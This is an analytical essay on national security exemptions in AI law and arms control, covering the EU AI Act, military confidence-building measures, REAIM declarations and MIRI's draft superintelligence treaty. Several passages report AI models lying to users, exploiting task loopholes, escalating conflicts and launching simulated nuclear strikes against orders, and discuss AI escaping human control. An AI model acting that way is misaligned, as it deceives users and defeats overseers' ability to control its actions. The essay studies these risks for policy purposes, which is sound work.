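The AI Act's national security exclusion covers private firms as well as state agencies. Member states had tried to put a similar clause into a proposed privacy regulation in 2021. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, argues that the exclusion ignores the Court's distinction between what agencies do themselves and work that involves private companies. A firm that runs a security service's watch-list would be outside the Act, although the Court's 2020 judgments suggest that EU rules should apply when a state enlists a private company. Vogiatzoglou holds that the Court's case law is part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above the Act, so the Court could narrow the exclusion in a future case.

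The conflict is less certain than it sounds, because the Court was interpreting a directive with different wording and lawmakers can usually decide what a new law covers. Excluding a firm's security work from the AI Act is also different from exempting that work from every EU law. Jurić thinks the Court might read the exclusion narrowly but also sees clear evidence that the Act's drafters wanted to exclude security work, even when private firms help with it. Prabu and Wisniak leave open whether judgments about electronic communications extend to AI.

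Vogiatzoglou's argument about data protection is stronger. EU data protection law has its own exclusion for national security, but the 2020 judgments limit it. The law would probably still apply to the ministry's use of the booking records in the watch-list example, because airlines collected them. Passengers could ask to see their data, and a data protection authority could supervise the system, unless national legislation proportionately restricted these rights. This protection depends on personal data, so it would not help with a model that detects missile launchers in satellite images.

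Vogiatzoglou also doubts that many systems will qualify for the AI Act's exclusion, since security agencies often lack the money and skills to build AI without industry. To avoid the Act, a company that also supplies the police would have to build a separate version for intelligence work. The bigger worry is that governments will apply the label "national security" to border control or ordinary policing. The Court defines a national security threat as one that could seriously destabilise a country, and distinguishes it from the general and permanent risk of disorder or crime. Vogiatzoglou notes that developers can hardly apply that distinction before they sell a system, because nobody knows yet which threats it will be used against.

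### How governments have used the security label

Prabu and Wisniak, both of ECNL, collected examples from four countries. France is the clearest case of AI being used for national security with little public oversight. A 2015 law gave the authorities broad powers to use algorithms to search large sets of communications metadata for possible terrorists, and they have since extended this to websites, messaging apps and web searches. A 2024 law also allowed an experimental algorithm to look for foreign interference. Prabu and Wisniak say that the precise scope and safeguards of the counter-terrorism programme remain unclear.

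The French parliament's intelligence committee called foreign interference an "omnipresent and lasting threat". The Court of Justice distinguishes national security threats from general and permanent risks, and the committee's description resembles the latter. If a court still accepted foreign interference as a national security threat, the government could keep renewing temporary powers.

The governments of Spain and Serbia have cited national security to keep welfare software secret. Spain's BOSCO system decides who gets help with electricity bills. The campaign group Civio asked for its source code in 2018, and the government refused on national security grounds. In 2025 the Spanish Supreme Court rejected that reason and ordered the government to provide access. Serbia's government gave the same reason when the country's equality commissioner asked to examine an algorithm used in social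 services.

These two cases are a good argument for outside review, because few people would call an electricity discount a matter of national security. They do not show that the AI Act's exclusion has caused harm, since both systems were in place before the Act took effect. The remaining examples are weaker. Hungary has used facial recognition against protesters, and France authorised AI cameras to monitor crowds at the 2024 Olympics, but by February 2026 neither government had justified these uses on national security grounds. Prabu and Wisniak warn that governments could do so in future. The evidence therefore gives reason to fear abuse but does not show how common abuse is, and secrecy makes that hard to find out.

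### The governments' reply

Governments have a strong case against publishing details of security systems. Jurić reports that during the AI Act negotiations, opponents of listing certain police systems in a public database successfully argued that doing so would reveal police capabilities to criminals and hostile states. This argument applies to public disclosure, but a judge or inspector can examine a system in private.

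A government may reply that judges would still lack the information they need. They see one case at a time and depend on the agency for evidence about the threat. If the agency says its model uncovered three plots, a judge cannot easily tell whether ordinary detective work would have found them. The judge might defer too readily or stop a useful programme without understanding what it prevents. This is a reason to use specialist reviewers with technical staff, which the Court of Justice's approach allows. The Strasbourg court looks at whether such bodies are independent, what powers they have and whether the public can scrutinise their work.

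Governments also argue that an AI treaty need not cover security because human rights treaties already do. CINGO answers that the European Convention does not bind Canada, Israel, Japan, Mexico or the United States, all of which took part in the negotiations. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does bind them, but no international court can give binding judgments under it. The governments' argument works better for European states, and Jurić considers the European Convention well suited to AI cases. Even there, a court can act only on evidence that comes to light. An AI treaty's duties to keep records and inform people would help produce that evidence, but the security exemption removes those duties. Litigation is also slow, and Civio waited seven years for its ruling.

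### Warnings to other governments

Court review would do little for a government that wants a warning from another state. If a model confused people with similar names, a passenger wrongly placed on the watch-list could go to court, but a neighbouring state using the same model without knowing about the flaw would have no comparable claim.

The Assembly's amendment would have helped a little by bringing security work back inside the AI convention, so that the Article 25(2) duty to exchange information about risks also covered that work. A government that discovered a dangerous flaw through its intelligence work would then have needed a security reason to withhold that information. Drafters of a future agreement could go further and apply the necessity test to each piece of information a government wanted to withhold.

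Someone would still have to decide whether withholding a detail was necessary. Within a country, a security-cleared judge can examine the secret evidence, but in a dispute between rival states, a government would have to show it to an international body whose members might include the other side's nationals. Trade panels and the International Court of Justice have reviewed some security claims between states, but the AI convention gives no court that role, and the Assembly did not propose giving one that role.

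## The case for sharing information before agreeing on limits

Starting with confidence-building measures (CBMs) and leaving limits for later would give governments less reason to argue over who may examine their secrets, because each would choose what to disclose. No state would have to give up a weapon or open its files to a foreign judge, so armed forces, which the Council of Europe's convention leaves out, could take part from the start.

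Horowitz and Scharre made an early version of the argument in their 2021 paper for CNAS. They think militaries are no more likely to forgo AI than electricity, so they listed possible measures to make military use of AI less dangerous. They described the drawbacks of each measure and did not recommend any.

Much of their concern is about encounters between rival forces in disputed areas. A human captain can make sense of an order like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". An autonomous patrol boat follows its programming, so even without a malfunction it may open fire when its commander would have held back. The other side then cannot tell whether anyone meant it to fire, and its own side cannot recall it if it has lost its radio link.

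Malfunctions add to the danger. In UNIDIR's 2022 framing paper, Puscas gives the examples of an air-defence system that fires at something harmless and a drone that strays into a neighbour's airspace at a tense moment. UNIDIR published a catalogue of risks in 2023, which Puscas summarises in the 2024 study. One group of risks comes from the technology itself, including safety flaws, cyberattacks and problems in how people work with it. The other concerns global security and covers miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons.

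### Explaining how an army uses AI

Publishing a strategy or doctrine for military AI is the least demanding way for a government to share information. Outsiders learn what the armed forces want to use AI for, which principles they follow and who is responsible when something goes wrong. The government can still keep secret the systems themselves, where they are and how well they work. A published doctrine may prevent an accident that starts with a wrong guess. For example, a country that wrongly assumes its neighbour's new drones will fire without human approval may set its own defences to fire sooner.

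A doctrine can also backfire. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a government that plainly ignores its own principles damages both its credibility and the principles. Puscas notes that national strategies do not by themselves build trust between adversaries or settle how two states would handle an incident.

Governments can also explain how they review weapons. Lawyers check whether the armed forces could use a new weapon lawfully, for example whether it can distinguish soldiers from civilians. Puscas suggests publishing the steps of the review and the departments involved, while withholding everything sensitive. The United States already urges other countries to conduct strict reviews but does not share its reviews of particular weapons. Published procedures could help a country with few AI specialists discover that a drone mistakes civilian buses for military vehicles before the drone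 enters service, but they would do little to show that the publishing state had reviewed its own drones properly.

States could similarly share how they test military AI. An air force might disclose that it tests every target-recognition model in weather that was absent from the training data, and say which officer must approve the model's release, without disclosing the scores or the conditions in which the model fails. The aim is to prevent accidents caused by haste. If two rivals each believe that the other is skipping tests to field its systems first, both have a reason to skip tests, and both may end up with unreliable weapons.

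This measure carries a risk because better testing makes a rival's weapons more effective as well as safer. Horowitz and Scharre leave governments to judge which matters more. The answer probably depends on the weapon. Everyone who flies near a border benefits when the other side's air-defence software can recognise an airliner, but few generals would want to help an enemy's attack drones hit their targets more often. The same worry applies to joint civilian research on AI safety, which Horowitz and Scharre compare to the American-Soviet space mission of 1975.

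In 1975, 35 states agreed in Helsinki to notify one another voluntarily of major military exercises, and later European agreements such as the Vienna Document built on this. A state could extend these notices to exercises with autonomous systems by giving the dates, the area and the kinds of vehicle involved, while keeping its tactics and software secret. A neighbour would then be less likely to mistake a drill for the start of an attack.

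The existing thresholds suit tanks better than drones. The 1999 Vienna Document limits how many exercises with more than 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks a state may hold in a year. A few dozen operators could launch a thousand drones without coming near either figure. An updated agreement would need to include uncrewed vehicles in its thresholds, or have states give notice whenever they operate these vehicles in large groups near a border. Neither rule would cover an AI system that only advises commanders, since an exercise with such a system may look like people sitting at computers.

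At a UNIDIR workshop in May 2024, participants raised the possibility of reporting incidents or signalling unexpected behaviour by an AI system. A state might tell others that its air-defence software had misidentified an aircraft, and under what general conditions, without revealing where the missile battery was. This could keep a neighbour from treating a stray missile as an attack, and it might alert other users of the same software. Such reporting is riskier than publishing doctrine or test procedures, because describing how a system fails can help others make it fail.

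### Rules for autonomous vehicles

Outsiders can see a drone but not its software. Horowitz and Scharre therefore suggest that states use paint, lights, flags or radio signals to show how autonomous their vehicles are. These marks would not reveal the code, sensors or mission. A captain who knew that a nearby boat was steering itself might read a sudden turn as a navigation error instead of a threat.

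Marking a vehicle as autonomous works only if other forces believe the mark and understand it. A navy could mark a remotely controlled boat as autonomous so that it could later blame the software for an attack. Degrees of autonomy are also hard to define, particularly for vehicles that switch between modes. Some operators have misunderstood their own automated systems badly enough to cause accidents, and a foreign captain would know even less about those systems. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal people trust but misread could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

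One proposed measure is an international agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. That agreement regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between the two navies and set up regular consultations. A version for autonomous systems could set rules for how vehicles behave when they meet, have states give notice before sending them into a disputed area, and add a hotline for urgent questions. States would disclose the rules their vehicles follow and some of their deployments, but not the software. The agreement is meant to prevent escalation in which one vehicle moves closer, another responds and someone eventually shoots.

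Compliance with rules on how drones behave is easier to check than compliance with most controls on AI, because anyone nearby can see whether a drone keeps its distance, even though they can't inspect its programming from outside. Some of these rules might also be self-enforcing. If every state declared that its drones would fire only when fired upon, and kept its word, each would have good reason not to attack the others' drones.

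A rule is much weaker when following it puts one side at a disadvantage. Older rules on capturing ships broke down in the First World War because submarines could not follow them without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack. China and the United States signed agreements on military encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents between their ships and aircraft have continued.

Horowitz and Scharre also consider keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as demilitarised zones or airliner routes. States would find this hardest to agree on where it mattered most, since a government may fear that keeping its drones away from a disputed island would weaken its claim.

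An incidents agreement and closed areas both go further than exchanging information. A rule that a drone must keep its distance restricts how a navy uses the drone, and a closed area restricts where. Horowitz and Scharre count both as confidence-building measures, but in the narrower sense of the term they are limits, though mild ones, because each state can still build whatever it likes.

### Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

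A promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions is more clearly a limit, although it too is on Horowitz and Scharre's list. Nuclear powers would declare that only a human can decide to launch, but they would not have to reveal how their command systems work or which AI tools help them detect an attack. The promise guards against a false alarm setting off a launch with nobody to question it. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov doubted and ignored a mistaken warning of an American attack.

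The promise has a drawback for a state that fears a first strike could kill its leaders. An automatic system that retaliates without them, known as a "dead hand", would deter such a strike, and the Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automatic one called Perimeter. Without one, leaders may feel more pressure to strike first or to act on an uncertain warning, so they might refuse to make the promise, or make it and cheat. Horowitz and Scharre think cheating would do the other parties little harm, because most states would promise only what they already intended to do. By the same reasoning, the promise would change few launch procedures and would mainly affect what nuclear powers believe about one another.

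Horowitz and Scharre also suggest banning nuclear weapons from uncrewed submarines, bombers and other vehicles that return to base. The ban would not cover missiles, which have always flown without a crew. In 2021 they knew of no state that had deployed a vehicle the ban would cover, which should make it easier to accept. However, Russia was reportedly developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

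Nuclear powers have resisted such commitments at the United Nations. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that all of them voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons.

### Which measures states prefer

At the 2024 workshop, UNIDIR asked the delegates to score proposals from 1 to 4 on political acceptability and on expected impact. Puscas reports the averages, some of which appear below.

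| Proposal | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share test practice | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold military talks on escalation scenarios | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree principles for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish weapons-review procedures | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Agree a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a UN expert group on CBMs | 2.5 | 2.7 |

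Delegates were most in favor of national strategies, which require the least of a government. They expected the most benefit from agreed principles, because these would commit governments to something. Talks between militaries rated well for both support and expected benefit. On weapons reviews, delegates were more willing to pay for training reviewers, which scored 3.3 for acceptability, than to publish their own procedures. A new expert group may have scored low partly because small delegations struggle to staff more meetings.

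These differences are modest, and Puscas cautions that the results illustrate only the views of participating states. The survey also left out vehicle markings and notice of exercises, so it does not show whether governments would accept the measures that most directly affect forces in the field.

### What states have accepted

The texts that states have endorsed so far contain mostly principles and offers to talk. The US-led Political Declaration of 2023 is voluntary, and so are the outcome documents of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started the same year.

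In December 2024 the two countries also sponsored UN General Assembly Resolution 79/239, which asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI in areas other than autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues report that only 31 member states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons. Many governments had probably not yet worked out a position. The Secretary-General's report encouraged states to consider CBMs at the regional level and to set up a dedicated process on military AI. It also recorded a concern that initiatives outside the UN, such as the Political Declaration and REAIM, could fragment the work.

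A year later the Assembly took a small step towards such a process. Resolution 80/58 called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, where states could discuss the Secretary-General's report. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Since the resolution called only for an exchange of views, opposition from the two largest nuclear powers is a poor sign for anything more demanding.

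Support for the REAIM documents has fallen since 2024.

| Summit | Outcome document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | *Call to Action* | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | *Blueprint for Action* | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | *Pathways to Action* | 45 | No | No |

Eighty-five states attended the A Coruña summit on 4 and 5 February 2026. Counts of the declaration's signatories differ because states kept signing after the summit ended. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, counted 35 at the time and described some governments as hesitant because of tension between the United States and its European allies. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later. The official list, in the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45 names.

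The list includes three nuclear powers (Britain, France and Pakistan) but not Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland or Slovakia, which had all co-sponsored Resolution 80/58 two months before the summit. Those five were evidently willing to discuss military AI, so their absence may have more to do with the A Coruña text or the diplomatic circumstances at the time.

REAIM (2026) devotes one paragraph of the *Pathways to Action* to CBMs. It invites states to share information about their policies, oversight, weapons reviews and risk assessments. It also suggests joint seminars and table-top exercises, visits to facilities, and "considering crisis-communication arrangements". Although the document is voluntary, it has its own security exemption. States are to share the information "where consistent with national security", and a similar condition applies to visits. These conditions add nothing legally,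 but they show how cautious governments are about even an invitation to be open.

The text falls well short of the measures that Horowitz and Scharre discussed. It does not mention marking vehicles, an incidents agreement or nuclear launch decisions. It encourages each state to keep audit trails and set up incident reporting within its own system, but not to report incidents to other states. According to RSIS, the summit also did not take up three of the five main recommendations from REAIM's expert commission, including a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons and a permanent forum for dialogue.

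Britain plans to seek a further agreement, the Manchester Compact, on disclosing AI risks and incidents. The compact would go further than the A Coruña text if it required governments to disclose incidents to one another. How much it could help prevent military accidents depends on whether it covers military and intelligence systems.

### Why the United States and China did not sign at A Coruña

At the summit, China's delegation expressed support for many of the ideas in the text. The delegation said that weapons should always remain under human control, promised transparency about policy and wanted the United Nations to play its "due role", according to the Foreign Ministry's account in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

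The same article summarises an explanation by Jin Liang, a reporter for the *Beijing Daily*. Jin writes that China found terms such as "responsible use" too vague, thought the framework could entrench Western dominance, and wanted room to develop military AI while it caught up. In Jin's view, the United States does not want international rules to slow it down while it is ahead, and prefers to write rules with its allies.

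Jin's account of Chinese motives is plausible but unofficial, and the account of American motives comes from a rival country's press. The claim about allies is also hard to reconcile with the fact that many of America's closest allies signed the document it refused to sign.

Voting at the United Nations gives some firmer evidence. The United States also opposed Resolution 80/58, and in the same month it voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons after supporting the previous year's version. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration in Washington is one likely reason for the reversal. The American refusal at A Coruña therefore looks like part of a wider retreat from multilateral texts on military AI. China did not oppose Resolution 80/58 or abstain on it, which fits its stated preference for UN talks. Many other governments share that preference. Afina reports in *The Global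 Prism of Military AI Governance* that many participants in five regional consultations in 2025 favoured the UN over outside initiatives for discussions between states.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible restrictions but do not want to be the only ones restricted. Jin makes the same point. The dilemma explains reluctance to accept limits better than it explains reluctance to share information. A state that stops building a weapon while its rival continues may lose a war, but one that publishes its test procedures and gets nothing in return loses little.

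The *Pathways to Action* combines confidence-building measures with recommendations on testing, weapons reviews and human judgement, so a government that disliked any of those recommendations had a reason not to sign. A government that refused might still accept a separate exchange of information, and the United States and China have since pursued their own talks on AI.

### Whether sharing information displaces limits

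Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons fear that governments will adopt confidence-building measures (CBMs) and stop there. Puscas reports that the Non-Aligned Movement was among those who warned against this in the Geneva talks, and Pakistan argued that CBMs take their meaning from the binding rules they accompany. Horowitz and Scharre concede that a broad code of conduct might undercut momentum towards deeper cooperation. They add that disagreement over its details could lead countries to start rival talks, as they think happened with rules for cyberspace.

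States' fear of weakening their case for a treaty can hold back confidence-building measures. Puscas suggests that some states may see a code of conduct for autonomous weapons as useful but decline to promote it for this reason.

Britain gave a fuller reply in Geneva in 2023. It said that a treaty could not adequately replace CBMs, that adopting CBMs does not rule out a treaty later, and that states would still need CBMs to put a treaty into practice. The third argument is the strongest, because states that banned automated nuclear launches would still need some way to ask one another about a suspicious test. The second does not address the critics' worry that a government that has published a strategy and attends the summits will face less pressure to accept anything stricter.

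Cold War history gives the British view some support. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, began negotiating the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1967, and signed it in 1972, the same year as their first agreement on strategic arms. Better communication clearly did not prevent limits on weapons. It is harder to show that it helped bring them about, since fear of nuclear war gave both governments a reason to pursue limits anyway, and they started without waiting for trust to build.

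The REAIM summits provide mixed evidence on this question. Their documents have moved from general principles towards practical steps, such as appointing an official in each defence ministry to oversee the responsible use of AI. But both leading AI powers have dropped out, and the third summit ended with no sign of a fourth. Governments that favour starting with information could answer their critics by naming the limits they hope to reach and setting a date to begin negotiating them, neither of which the *Pathways to Action* does.

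## The case for limits that also bind military and intelligence programmes

Some researchers want an agreement that sets out its limits from the start and applies them to armies and intelligence services as well as companies. They worry mainly that an AI system far more capable than people could escape human control. If such a system would threaten everyone no matter who built it, a treaty that stops companies but not defence ministries from building it achieves little.

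The fullest draft of such a treaty comes from staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes fifteen articles under which the United States and China would lead other countries in halting progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

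### Whether it matters who builds the system

The argument depends on there being a real chance of losing control of AI. Scher and colleagues point out that developers train a model rather than write its rules by hand, so they cannot simply give it a goal. Models in 2025 still lied to users and exploited loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. Whether a much more capable system would disempower humanity is a matter of judgement. In a 2023 survey that the draft cites, 38% of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task, while most gave a lower chance. A government could still want a halt without thinking catastrophe likely. Scher and colleagues note that regulators already guard against far less probable accidents at nuclear plants.

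Who builds an AI system affects how likely an accident is. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government might run its own project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that powerful, uncontrolled AI would be extremely dangerous whichever country built it, but that some safeguards could lower the risk. A board could have legal power to block the training of new models, and staff could have a protected channel for dissent. A state laboratory might also be better than a company at keeping foreign spies from stealing a model. But these measures would not change how far the harm would spread if the system escaped, and other governments would have to take a secret laboratory's safeguards on trust.

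They might also doubt whether their own restraint achieved anything. MIRI argues that a single reckless project outside the agreement could cancel out the caution of every country inside it, and the same reasoning applies to an exempt laboratory in a member state. This is an overstatement if each project adds its own share of risk. Suppose ten projects each have an independent 2% chance of losing control of a system. The chance that at least one does is about 18%, and closing all but one exempt project cuts it to 2%. However, governments would probably move researchers and chips into the exempt project, and a rival that noticed would expand its own, so an exemption that at first covered one small laboratory could end up covering most of the dangerous work.

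The argument applies much better to loss of control than to other dangers. A model that can help make a biological weapon is dangerous mainly when the wrong people can use it, so a copy locked inside a military network may be less dangerous than one sold to the public, unless someone steals it or the state wants the weapon. Air-defence software that mistakes airliners for missiles is dangerous because of where an army installs it, and a small model can make that mistake as easily as a large one. The danger of mass surveillance depends almost entirely on who operates the system. The operator may be the government that signs the treaty, and court review addresses that problem more directly.

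### What the draft would limit

Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits computation instead. Training that uses fewer than 10²² arithmetic operations needs no permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must report the training in advance, use only approved techniques and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ operations and further training of older models above 10²³.

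Sixteen Nvidia H100s, a type of AI chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times as much computation as the upper threshold allows.

Training limits are hard to enforce unless inspectors know where the chips are. The draft agreement would require each country to put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities declared to a new technical body, and to give that body a register of the chips' types, numbers and locations. Companies could keep their chips and continue running existing models on them. The 120-day deadline for countries to comply looks optimistic, because authorities are expected to need two years to find all the smallest clusters, according to the draft's own appendix.

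A fixed ceiling would also become less effective as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after about two years developers could match a 10²⁵-operation model without crossing the ceiling. A later MIRI analysis, from December 2025, suggested that the computation needed to catch up with existing models might fall sixtyfold a year, which would shorten the wait to about seven months. The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on more efficient AI chips, and on ways to spread training across unmonitored sites. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, remains unrestricted. The head of the technical body could tighten the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless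 the United States and China both approved it.

### What armies and intelligence services could still do

The draft has no general security exemption. Its duties fall on each state as a whole, so they apply to a defence ministry's laboratory just as they do to a company's.

| Security activity | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Running an existing model to analyse intelligence or guide weapons | Allowed, with monitoring of large chip clusters |
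| Training a model with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Training a model with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs American and Chinese approval |
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned without special permission |
| Classified research on more capable general-purpose AI | Banned, or open to review by the technical body |
| Spying to check whether other countries comply | Protected, within international law |

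An American intelligence agency that wanted to train a translation model on intercepted messages, using 10²³ operations, would have to show its code and data to the technical body's staff, and a Chinese inspector could refuse permission. The staff would look at the data under supervision, and inspectors could not take any of it away. Scher and colleagues expect classified material to need this kind of protection, but an agency that withheld too much could lose the right to train the model. The technical body could permit some activities it considered safe, possibly including military ones, but either country could veto its decision.

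Article VII lets the technical body rely more on automated monitoring at sensitive data centres and give foreign inspectors less physical access to them. Scher and colleagues included this provision because armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres. It is a form of managed access and does not exempt these sites, since an army must switch off its chips if the technical body cannot establish how they are being used. Scher and colleagues concede that other countries may consider the provision unfair.

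The draft leaves much of military AI unregulated. An army could use an existing model to choose targets or steer drones, and no article requires a human to approve a strike or a nuclear launch. The agreement might prevent a superintelligent weapon, but it would do almost nothing about faulty missile-warning software and creates no general duty to tell other governments about such faults.

A state could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, terms taken from arms-control treaties. It would first have to surrender or disable all its large chip clusters, including military ones. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still act against it, by force if necessary.

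### From sharing information to binding rules

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once. They describe a possible path in six stages, the first two made up mostly of confidence-building measures. The American and Chinese leaders would begin with a joint declaration that included a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Both countries would start tracking AI chips and fund research on verification.

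In the second stage they would open secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials and notify each other before large training runs. Once a year they would exchange confidential reports on their "high-consequence" AI systems, covering each system's purpose, abilities, hardware and data centres, but not its code or trained weights. This is much more than the *Pathways to Action* invites states to share, and the plan makes no exception for military systems. A government could, however, define "high-consequence" narrowly to leave some military systems out of its reports.

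In the third stage, countries would negotiate limits and test verification, and in the fourth the full agreement would take effect. They would then use the halt to work out how to build superintelligence safely, and in the sixth stage they would build it.

This path partly addresses the fear that governments will share information and stop there, because everyone would know from the start which limits came next. But the stages have no dates, and delay is harmful by the proposal's own reasoning, because each year of talks would leave more chips to find and more time to build secret facilities.

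### Limits on military AI alone

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) proposes almost the reverse, which is to study limits on the computation that armed forces use for AI and leave civilian developers unrestricted. Fujimoto and Benz work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States but write in a personal capacity.

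Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to help lead because diplomats cannot write rules for dangers that nobody has defined or can measure. Nuclear inspectors can identify a banned missile by the radiation from its warheads, but no comparable test shows whether a model will start a war. They cite simulations in which five language models, including GPT-4, acted as national leaders and all tended to escalate conflicts. In a later study of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders. These were simulations with general-purpose models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about how a purpose-built military system would behave now. Still, the results give a state a reason to care how its rival makes decisions. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each side might even insist that the other keep humans in charge of its weapons.

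Limiting only military computation would avoid a fight with the technology industry but bring back the dual-use problem, because a company could train a powerful model for civilian customers and the army could adopt it afterwards. Fujimoto and Benz define military AI by whether military institutions develop, operate or use it, which would seem to leave out a civilian spy agency. They suspect that computation predicts danger better in military systems than in AI generally, but they have not tested this and call for research.

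They also accept that it may be too early for AI arms control, and they see confidence-building measures as useful in the meantime.

### Whether the major powers would agree

Recent diplomacy gives little reason to expect agreement. The United States has opposed even informal UN talks on military AI, and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that as of mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to accept a halt, and that the United States would give up its technological lead by accepting one.

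They reply that leaders would act if they understood the danger. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to alliances between enemies, such as the Western powers' alliance with the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. China's Nationalists and Communists likewise suspended a civil war to fight Japan. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that an alarming crisis, a near miss or public pressure could quickly change what is politically possible.

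The comparison has obvious weaknesses, some of which MIRI concedes. Germany and Japan had already invaded their neighbours, whereas superintelligence does not yet exist and experts disagree about the danger. Superintelligence also tempts governments in a way that an invading army does not, because each may hope to control it and gain a decisive advantage.

MIRI has made the plan easier for the two strongest powers to accept. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, created a 15-member council that could order an inspection of a suspected site by majority vote. The November 2025 draft starts with a council of only the United States and China, which must both agree to an inspection. Either could therefore keep inspectors out of its own military bases or block a finding that it had broken the rules. For the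 two countries whose programmes matter most, this veto could have much the same effect as a security exemption.

### What inspectors would learn

Critics of arms control argue, as Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge, that openness can reveal weaknesses to an enemy. Armies have particular reason to worry about the draft because a rival could learn from its register where they keep their AI chips, and one stated purpose of gathering chips together is to make them easier to disable if a country cheats. Scher and colleagues can cite a precedent in START I, the 1991 nuclear treaty under which Washington and Moscow exchanged the coordinates of their strategic arms. But missiles on submarines could survive an attack on the listed sites, and data centres can't be concealed at sea in the same way.

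The draft promises to protect state secrets, and inspectors who visit a suspected site may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. Yet Article X also requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it learns. The draft's confidentiality rules would therefore keep American military secrets from the public and from smaller countries, but not from China. Protecting those secrets from China would require monitoring methods that never collect them, which Scher and colleagues say still need development.

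Article X would also limit how governments enforce their secrecy laws. A defence contractor who reported a hidden training run in good faith, whether to the coalition or directly to a foreign government, would be protected from prosecution at home and offered asylum abroad. This could deter cheating, because a large secret project needs many people to keep quiet. But an intelligence service seems very unlikely to recommend that its government sign an agreement with this provision.

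### The temptation to cheat

If every other country stopped, a hidden programme could take the lead with less effort. MIRI expects inspectors to find most existing chips, but its reply on cheating offers a guess that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. If a government gathered even 10,000 of these chips in one place, they could reach the draft's ceiling in a little over a day, at the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume. In 100 days they could do about 85 times as much computation as the ceiling allows.

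MIRI replies that a project of that size would be hard to hide and that unmonitored chips would gradually wear out. A hidden project would also need people who know how to improve AI. MIRI roughly guesses that progress in training methods would fall to a third of its current pace if the top 500 researchers stopped work, and inspectors could keep track of 500 people. But MIRI admits that it has no good working definition of the research it wants to restrict. The plan also assumes that people do most of the research, which is a less safe assumption now than in November 2025 because AI systems do a growing share of it.

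The Biological Weapons Convention is also a discouraging precedent, since it still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. Fujimoto and Benz attribute this partly to dual-use research and the number of private firms and laboratories involved, and they expect military AI to be even harder to verify. They respond that these obstacles make the danger more urgent. That is a reason to look for better verification methods, but the argument does not provide any.

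MIRI relies on deterrence where inspection fails. Article XII would let a member use sanctions against a country that was trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. The council would review the attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built them, has faced sanctions ever since and kept its arsenal. An airstrike on a Chinese or American data centre could start a nuclear war, so each government might reasonably doubt that the other would order one.

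## How far an exemption reaches and who decides

A government that invokes a security exemption usually knows more about the threat than anyone who might question it. International courts and trade panels have mostly given governments wide discretion, but they require them to act honestly and do not let them decide every fact themselves. The United States rejects that approach, although it proposed the clause at issue in most of the recent cases.

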